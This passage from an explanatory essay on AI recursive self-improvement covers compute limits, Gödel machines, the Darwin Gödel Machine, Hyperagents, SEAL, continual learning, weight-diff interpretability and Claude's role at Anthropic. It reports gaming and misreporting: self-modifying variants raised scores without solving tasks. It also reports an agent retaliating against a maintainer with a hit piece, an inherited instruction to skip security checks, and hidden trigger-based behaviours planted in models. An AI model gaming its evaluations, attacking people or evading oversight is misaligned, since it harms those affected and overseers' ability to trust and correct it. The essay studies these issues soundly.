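Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to produce a 15% gain. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Even a fourfold gain, spread over the 16 points the index had risen since early 2025, would be only about 9% a point, which would put *k* for AI research just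 under 0.6.

This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold improvement each year. With that figure and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and AI research has already passed it. But research effort has probably been growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They also think the gain from each point has been increasing. The calculation is therefore better evidence that AI research could be near the threshold than that it is safely below it.

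### When computing power is fixed

Research requires experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a researcher takes a week to write the code for an experiment and then waits a week for chips to run it. An AI model that writes code ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 2 weeks to 1.1, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. A later model that is ten times faster again cuts the cycle only to 1.01 weeks, a further gain of about 9%. Because the same improvement in coding speed contributes far less to research the second time, *b* in the mathematical model falls as capabilities rise, and *k* falls with it.

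This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues think Good was wrong to treat an explosion as certain. Software that did all the work of human researchers would still have to wait for the chips. The wait could be long. They cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

The problem would be smaller if clever researchers could manage with fewer or smaller experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

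Training the finished models takes chips too, and many better algorithms seem to pay off mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training:

C = min(A, T) × T

With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until the developer gets more chips.

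Computing power isn't fixed. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This creates another, slower feedback loop that depends on factories, power stations and banks. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

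Still, the need for chips lets institutions intervene without understanding any change to a model's weights. Data centers need land, electricity and usually permission. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. An improvement that needs only better code requires no such permission, so the more an AI system can do with the chips it already has, the less useful this kind of control is.

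## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

Researchers have built agents that improve by editing their own code, without changing the chips or the underlying model. The idea is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite will help, which is about as strict as change control can be. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formal statements that refer to themselves.

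### Proof before every change

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the goal. The goal is a utility function *u*, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

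1. The proof searcher writes a possible rewrite and tries to prove that u(switch now) > u(keep searching).
2. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace all of the software, including the proof searcher.
3. If it doesn't, the old code stays and the search goes on.

This test is strict because the right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a rewrite passes only if it is better than waiting for any of them. Schmidhuber concluded that each change that passes is the best available, given the goal and the axioms. The test also protects the goal, because the machine could adopt a new utility function only after proving that the change was useful according to the old one.

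But almost no useful change to a real AI system has such a proof. Suppose a coding agent could add a tool that runs tests. The benefit depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool and on which bugs the agent encounters, and nobody has axioms for either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

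*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify improvements. The result resembles Rice's theorem of 1953, that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what programs do. Schmidhuber had answered such objections by noting that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. *The Self-Improvement Problem* likewise allows certification when the tests and the set of proposals are bounded. Schmidhuber also argued that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much either. This argument is less convincing, since engineers improve software every day by relying on tests.

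### Trusting an equally strong successor

Even in a world simple enough for proofs, a self-modifying agent would have trouble approving a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent with a safe default action. The agent takes a different action only if it has a proof, in some formal system *T*, that the action is at least as good as the default. An outsider who trusts *T* can easily see why this is safe, because the agent either takes the default or has proof that its action is at least as good.

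Now the agent considers a successor that works in the same way and uses the same *T*. To approve it by the same argument, the agent has to establish within *T* that whatever the successor proves is true. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ." The agent then needs □φ → φ for every relevant statement φ. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that (with ⊢ for "proves"):

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

*T* can therefore prove □φ → φ, meaning that φ holds if *T* proves it, only if *T* can already prove φ. In the simplest case, φ is "0 = 1," and □φ → φ amounts to "*T* never proves that 0 = 1," which means that *T* is free of contradictions. Gödel had shown in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and Löb's theorem extends the point to other statements. If *T* proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including that the successor's default action was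 the worst one possible.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares show that it also affects Gödel machines. The machine cannot prove that a new machine with the same axioms is consistent, so it may be unable to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, but it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine itself cannot prove.

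Just giving the agent the missing trust makes things worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button at some point. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. So it waits, and because the same reasoning applies at every later step, it never presses the button.

Several partial solutions exist. An agent can start with a strong system, T₇, that can prove a slightly weaker one, T₆, sound, and so on down, but it runs out of systems after seven rewrites. Another sequence never runs out, but its soundness proofs apply only to certain statements, such as that the AI does not destroy the world before a given time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions restricting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite.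 In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that reason with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem does not hold. They call their results mathematical sketches and say that one of them depends on a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Alf Ross's puzzle about amending clauses is similar, since it also concerns how a rule can authorize its own replacement. States can replace such rules anyway because judges, officials and voters accept the new rule without a proof. Builders of working self-modifying agents also do without a proof, relying on test scores instead of acceptance.

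### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a coding test. It borrows from evolution the idea of keeping many variants alive at once. Zhang and colleagues started it with one simple agent, built on Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The agent had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. Each round then had five steps:

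1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Better scores raise an agent's chances, and each working "child" it already has lowers them.
2. *Propose an edit.* A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. *Make the edit.* The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
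4. *Test the child.* It attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents go on to 200 in total.
5. *Keep or discard.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents multiplies two numbers. With α for the share of tasks solved and *n* for the number of working children, an agent's weight is:

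w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. The better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent, but after nine children its weight also falls to 0.05. Weak agents can still be chosen because a change that lowers the score now may make a larger improvement possible later. The best agent's lineage on one benchmark included two such drops in score.

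### What 80 rounds achieved

In SWE-bench, the main benchmark, an agent tries to fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the fix. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a 200-task subset, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

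The edits were ordinary changes that an engineer could have written and easily reviewed. They let the editing tool show a range of lines and replace one piece of text instead of the whole file. They also had the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed, scoring them on the benchmark subsets:

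| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to recursive improvement. There the original agent made all the edits, so the editor never improved, yet the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 points. Some of the gain therefore came from agents getting better at improving agents, but most of it didn't require that. The comparison also somewhat favors the full system, because its run cost more than twice as much as the simpler one.

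The Polyglot figures show a danger of choosing agents by score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. With many candidates and few tasks, the winner is usually partly lucky. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues more generally that a better score on held-out data isn't enough if the agent can keep enlarging the set of candidates without getting more data.

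Only some of the improvements carried over to other models. The code the system had developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 19.0% to 59.5%. The code from the Polyglot run, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A gain of about one point is weak evidence that the improvements generalize, though Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence. On Polyglot, giving the starting agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-editing had produced.

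The models' weights, the benchmark, the rules for the archive, and the procedure in step 2 that proposed edits all stayed fixed. The agent could change how it worked but not how its work was judged. The model that proposed edits received the benchmark's hidden tests, which could have let answers leak into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this. In a side experiment, however, some variants raised their score without solving the task.

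### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine works best on coding tasks, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limitation in *Hyperagents*. Jenny Zhang, who also led the earlier project, did most of the work during an internship at Meta.

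A hyperagent is a single program that contains a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. At the start, the meta agent received only the location of the code and of past results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. Pu and colleagues use *U* for the procedure that revises how a system learns. A hyperagent can change *U*, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine left an important part of it fixed.

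The team tested hyperagents on four kinds of task:

- coding, with the Polyglot benchmark;
- predicting whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper;
- writing reward functions, the scoring rules by which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move;
- grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which the team held back to test whether better ways of improving would carry over to a new subject.

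In coding, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, roughly as large a gain as the older system's. The median scores over five runs on the next two tasks were:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
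| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The progress on paper decisions looks larger than it was because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format. Correctly formatted guesses would have scored far better. Hyperagents did beat existing programs that people had designed for these tasks, which scored 0.630 and 0.348. Their lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so an editable procedure did about as well as one that engineers had rewritten for each task.

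The grading test gives the best evidence that the meta agents had become better at improving things. The team took meta agents that had developed on the paper-review and robotics tasks, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader. The median score rose from 0.0 to 0.630, while the original meta agent's median was 0.0. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, almost as high as transferring the whole program, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. So the useful part of what carried over was the ability to make improvements, which the definition of RSI requires. But the starting score was again zero because of formatting, and part of the skill may have been knowing to fix that.

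The advantage nearly disappeared after 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing. Hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier experience gave hyperagents a head start, but these results show no sign of gains that keep growing from round to round. Zhang and colleagues write that the experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

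Some hyperagents started keeping records. One wrote code that tracked scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 predicted paper decisions most accurately but was too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two.

The team kept the weights, the tasks and the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the method for choosing parents. The programs ran in containers with limits on time, memory and computing power, and without general access to the internet. The team withheld the final test tasks from the agents, logged every edit and published the logs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden final tests don't stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on. They also warn that self-modifying systems could eventually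 change faster than people can audit them, which may make such safeguards impractical.

### Later in 2026

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports much higher scores for newer systems. One reached 56.7% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, and another reached 78.3%, along with 93.3% on Polyglot. These systems used different models from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so their scores don't replicate its results or show how much of the gain comes from better self-editing.

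Two changes in method are more informative than the scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform, not by their own results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the original Gödel machine. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) brings back a weaker form of the proof. Suppose 80 harmful changes are tested, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. The paper therefore limits the risk of accepting any harmful change across the whole series, and allows each change only a share of that risk. A lower limit lets through fewer harmful changes, but it also rejects more good ones and requires more testing.

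### Comparison with a firm that revises its procedures

These agents resemble a firm rewriting its staff manual, in that each change is a piece of text. An engineer can read it, compare it with the previous version and see which agent it came from, much as anyone can trace the history of a company's charter through Delaware's files. Eighty edits in two weeks is also a pace that one reviewer could follow.

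The Darwin Gödel Machine writes a proposal for each edit, but it adds the modified agent to its archive as long as the agent still works, even if the proposal was wrong about the problem. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) observes that gains at the end of a run don't show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it. Firms also adopt changes for bad reasons, but when the Indian mills dropped a practice, researchers could ask the owners why. The hyperagents' notes offer something similar, but they are only the system's own account.

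Institutions and AI agents differ most in how easily their changes can be copied. The mills needed months of hands-on help to adopt new practices, and later lost some of them. An engineer can copy an agent's code exactly in seconds, as many times as needed, and every copy keeps all the changes, along with any faults. The same code can still have different effects, as the results with different models show.

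Exact copies also make it possible to test a change without risking the original, and to undo it. The archive holds every version that worked, and loading an old version's code brings back the old agent, apart from the ordinary randomness in a model's answers, whereas Hungary's parliament could restore its constitutional court's old rules but not the court of 2010. To bring back the old agent, the engineer must also restore any notes it kept, the company that supplies the model must still offer the same version, and the model's weights must have stayed frozen. The agent must also have done nothing outside its container that restoring a file cannot undo.

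## Models that change their own memory and weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents edited the code around a model that stayed the same. An agent in everyday use can also change its later behavior by editing a file that describes its character, adding to its stored memories, or writing material for further training of its own weights. People can read the file and the memories, but not the weights.

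### A file that describes the agent

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, keeps each agent's settings in a folder of text files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AGENTS.md contains the operating rules, SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, and MEMORY.md its long-term memories. OpenClaw gives these files to the model on every turn, so an edit can affect the agent's next action. The default SOUL.md includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," addressed to the agent.

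In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's anonymous operator later shared its SOUL.md file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." The operator did not know when that instruction had appeared in the file.

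Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file, the agent added to it, and nobody told the agent to attack him. He puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75% rather than higher because the operator could have ordered the attack or made up the file.

This SOUL.md was as easy to read as a bylaw, but the operator apparently kept no dated versions of it and relied on the agent to report its own edits. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

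One remedy is to take away write access. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents and let none of them edit its own SOUL.md, to prevent the kind of drift that Shambaugh had described. An agent's memories can still change its behavior when that file is locked.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write material for its own further training. Their system, SEAL, works as follows when the aim is to learn the contents of a short passage:

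1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. Zweiger and colleagues call this list a *self-edit*.
2. A program trains the model on the self-edit, which changes its behavior through a small set of added weights.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program tries several self-edits for each passage, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write more like it.

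The last step is what makes SEAL more than ordinary training on machine-written text, because the model gets better at teaching itself. With a model of 7 billion weights, the share of correct answers was:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's statements, without step 4 | 39.7% | 41.0% |
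| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Step 4 added 7.3 points when the model learned a single passage but only 2.8 when it learned 200 together. The model's statements outperformed GPT-4.1's after two rounds of step 4, and further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

In a second test, a smaller model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before it had learned to choose settings. Settings chosen by people succeeded every time. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

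SEAL changes how a model learns, but the procedure that makes these changes stays fixed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit can contain only training data and settings. The questions in step 3 are also supplied to the model, along with the passages. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future model could write its own questions, which would let it learn from text that comes without them. It would also let the model write the test that decides which of its changes to keep.

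When Zweiger and colleagues updated SEAL on a series of passages, one at a time and without measures to prevent forgetting, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. An engineer could read every self-edit and still not foresee the decline, because each one lists facts about a single passage and doesn't show which other passages the model will now get wrong.

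### Continual learning in 2026

Researchers call this problem *catastrophic forgetting*, and they call the attempt to overcome it *continual learning*. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question with a worked example, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's choice of words toward the teacher's. Because the teacher is the same model, this training doesn't move the student far from its usual behavior.

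With this method, one model learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medical cases, and kept the earlier skills. Under ordinary training, it began to lose each skill as soon as it started on the next. But the method took about four times as long, and the model still lost some of its general abilities. Trained models also sometimes began an answer with words like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, a phrasing they had learned from the teacher.

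Models seem to have more trouble retaining isolated facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on 20 invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. When they trained each fact by repeating one statement, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts after the whole sequence. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it correctly answered 46%. Versions of the teacher-student method in which the student wrote its own answers reached 27% to 31%, so the best method may depend on what the model is learning.

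Whether the model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how the researchers trained the model on later facts. An engineer who approves an update therefore can't know how long its effects will last, because that depends on future updates.

Forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, O'Neill and colleagues measured the likelihood it still assigned to a plain statement of that fact. Training had raised this likelihood, and typically 69% of the increase remained. An overseer therefore can't conclude that a model has lost an earlier lesson just because its answers show no sign of it.

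For a company that sells a model, continual learning also disrupts approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback is "loss of certification" rather than the computing power required, because every benchmark report, safety review and outside sign-off refers to one exact set of weights. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. The approvals would still match the file, but they wouldn't show that the updated model behaves like the one people tested.

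### Five layers and a formula

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, brings these kinds of change into one framework. It divides an agent into five layers: the original training, the later training that sets its values and manners, its description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights while in use. Each layer gets a score for *governance load*, meaning roughly how hard it is to oversee:

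g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, *c* how strongly it affects behavior, *r* how easily people can reverse a change, and *o* how well they can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. The small constant ε, which Tallam sets at 0.05, keeps the score from becoming infinite when people can observe almost nothing. For memory and weights, Tallam's inputs give:

- Memory: 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61
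- Weights: 0.20 × 1.00 × (1 − 0.10) / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90

The self-description changes most often but scores only 0.02, because people can read it and undo the changes. The two layers of earlier training score 0.07 and 0.08, mainly because they rarely change.

Tallam calls the inputs illustrative, and nobody has measured them, but the ranking depends heavily on them. Raising the observability of weights from 0.15 to 0.30 lowers their score to about 0.51, below the score for memory. Reversibility matters even more. An engineer who saved the old weights can restore them exactly, so *r* should be close to 1 rather than 0.10, which lowers the score almost to zero. The formula helps identify which facts about a system an overseer needs, such as whether anyone kept a copy of the old weights, but the overseer has to get those facts elsewhere.

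### Whether undoing a change restores behavior

Tallam also tested what happens when someone undoes only the most visible change. The agent began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. In the edited description, it was concise and decisive. One group of agents then worked through requests such as a user's complaint that "our team hates long analysis," and decided which exchanges to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

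The agents in each of the four conditions gave advice on five difficult tasks, such as whether to install an urgent security patch with incomplete information. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 7:

| Condition | Decisiveness | Fit with the current description |
|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
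| Careful description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the decisiveness score from 2.0 to 7.0, and the restoration lowered it only to 5.4, so 3.4 of the 5 added points (68%) remained. Someone who checked only the description would have concluded that the original agent was back.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Tallam, a single author at the company Kamiwaza AI, tested one family of models on five tasks and used a judge from the same family. The study also had no condition in which the agent heard the same requests but kept its careful description throughout, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.68 came from the edited description and how much from the users' requests for speed.

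A later pilot tested models from two companies on ten tasks and measured mathematically how far their answers had moved. Most of the shift again remained. But the memories were unrelated technical questions and answers, and Tallam acknowledges that almost any added text might have moved the answers as much.

Institutions also keep some of the effects of a rule after repealing it. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Six began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, perhaps because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. When the centers dropped the fine about twelve weeks later, lateness stayed high. By Tallam's measure, the share of the effect that remained was close to 1.

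Research on *organizational imprinting* covers much longer periods. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that industries founded in the same era still organized work in similar ways many decades later. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined an imprint as a feature that an organization takes on from its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps after those surroundings change. Founding is the clearest such period, so a rule that an old company adopts and soon repeals may have much less lasting effect than one it started with.

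James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton found that removing an imprint can harm a company. They studied young Silicon Valley technology companies whose founders had different ideas about how to hire, motivate and manage people. When a company's leaders later switched to a different model of employment, more employees left, especially those who had been there longest, and the company's performance suffered. Leaders could easily rewrite the policy, but the old one had also shaped who worked there and what they expected.

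Changes to an AI agent are much easier to undo than changes to a company if the agent's weights have stayed the same. Tallam notes that both restoring the description and clearing the memories gives the model exactly the input it started with. The 0.68 therefore measures an incomplete reversal, which an engineer could have completed by deleting a file. A company can't delete its employees' habits, and if it replaces the employees, it also loses habits it wanted to keep, as the Indian mills did when new plant managers arrived.

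The advantage is smaller when an agent has been learning for months, because restoring an old copy also discards everything useful it has learned since. The engineer also has to know when the trouble began. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which faulty test tasks led a hyperagent to add an instruction to skip a standard security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after evolving further with clean tests. To fix the agent, someone would have had to find the instruction or go back to a version from before it appeared.

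### Reading a change in the weights

Engineers could catch many problems before release if they could read a change in a model's weights as they read a change in a file. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt so far. The researchers made 4,760 small weight changes, each of which gave a model a hidden tendency to bring up a different topic. One model, for example, brought up basketball in its answers only when a message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. The researchers then trained an *adapter*, a further small weight change that makes an altered model describe what its training had added.

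The adapter's descriptions of 100 changes it had not seen before scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Asking the altered model what topic it had been trained on scored 1.21, and asking it 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when a different kind of signal triggered the hidden interest.

It failed at two other things an overseer would need. No adapter found the secret code itself in any of the 100 cases, for any of the five models tested. And an adapter trained to name hidden topics was almost useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, scoring 1.25. An engineer would have to know what kind of change she was looking for to choose the right adapter, but overseers worry most about changes nobody expected.

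Other methods compare the two models from outside or look at their internal activity. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds words that a model favors more after training than before, and can separate two topics if the model trained on both. These words give an auditor good clues about the subject of the training, but are far from enough to predict the model's behavior. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is the first to test whether a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain language can also describe the difference between two models.

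In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation researchers have confirmed at one point in training may not hold at another. A model can keep an ability while the parts that produce it change. Its internal representations also drift, so a comparison of two versions can show differences that don't matter. If a model updated its weights every night, engineers would have to recheck their explanations after each update.

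Questioning an employee is better than this in some ways, because a manager can ask about anything and follow up on a vague answer, while each of Goel and colleagues' adapters answers only the question it was trained on. If the employee lies, the manager can often find out from colleagues or e-mails. For a weight change, the nearest equivalent check is to read the training material, if someone has kept it. That material is usually far easier to read than the weights, but it can mislead. Pu and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking training weakened a model's safety.

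An engineer can also do things with a model that a manager can't do with an employee. She can keep the version from before the change, ask both versions the same thousand questions, and start each conversation afresh so that neither version learns from earlier questions. But the comparison reveals only differences that the questions bring out. A tester who knew the form of the secret phrase could try all 1,000 three-digit codes in an afternoon, but without that knowledge she would have no reason to begin a message with "Your SEP code is."

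## Claude's part in building its successors at Anthropic

Continual learning changes a model already in use, but AI companies still make most of their progress by training new models. At Anthropic, the current version of Claude does a growing share of the work of building the next one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how AI took over more of the company's coding. For the first few years, people wrote the code themselves. Then chatbots supplied short snippets that engineers pasted into their files, and by 2025 agents were editing whole files. Agents now also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Favaro and Clark reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and they say no such system exists yet. Good's looser test doesn't require full autonomy, so a company could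 meet it while still employing thousands of people.

### What Claude does and what people decide

Engineers at Anthropic can give Claude a loosely described problem and let it choose the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two or three days.

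Claude is very good at running experiments toward a goal someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting program was, so this doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

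In another project, a group of Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

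Claude's judgment about what to try next is harder to measure. Favaro and Clark report a test using 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

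METR also found in November 2026 that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI developer into 62 tasks and estimated how much of each one AI usually does. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses. According to a summary on the website Globaia, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, allocate computing power and decide what to release. If the ratings are about right, people have kept the decisions that senior managers would normally make, and AI has taken over much of the work that those managers would give to their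 staff.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people can oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 1% of its AI research and development in March 2026, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August.

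The figures use a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from 0 (work without AI) to 5 (work without people). At level 4, where AI leads, a person makes a high-level request, Claude does most of the task, and a person approves the result. In August, Claude was at least collaborating in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was at level 5.

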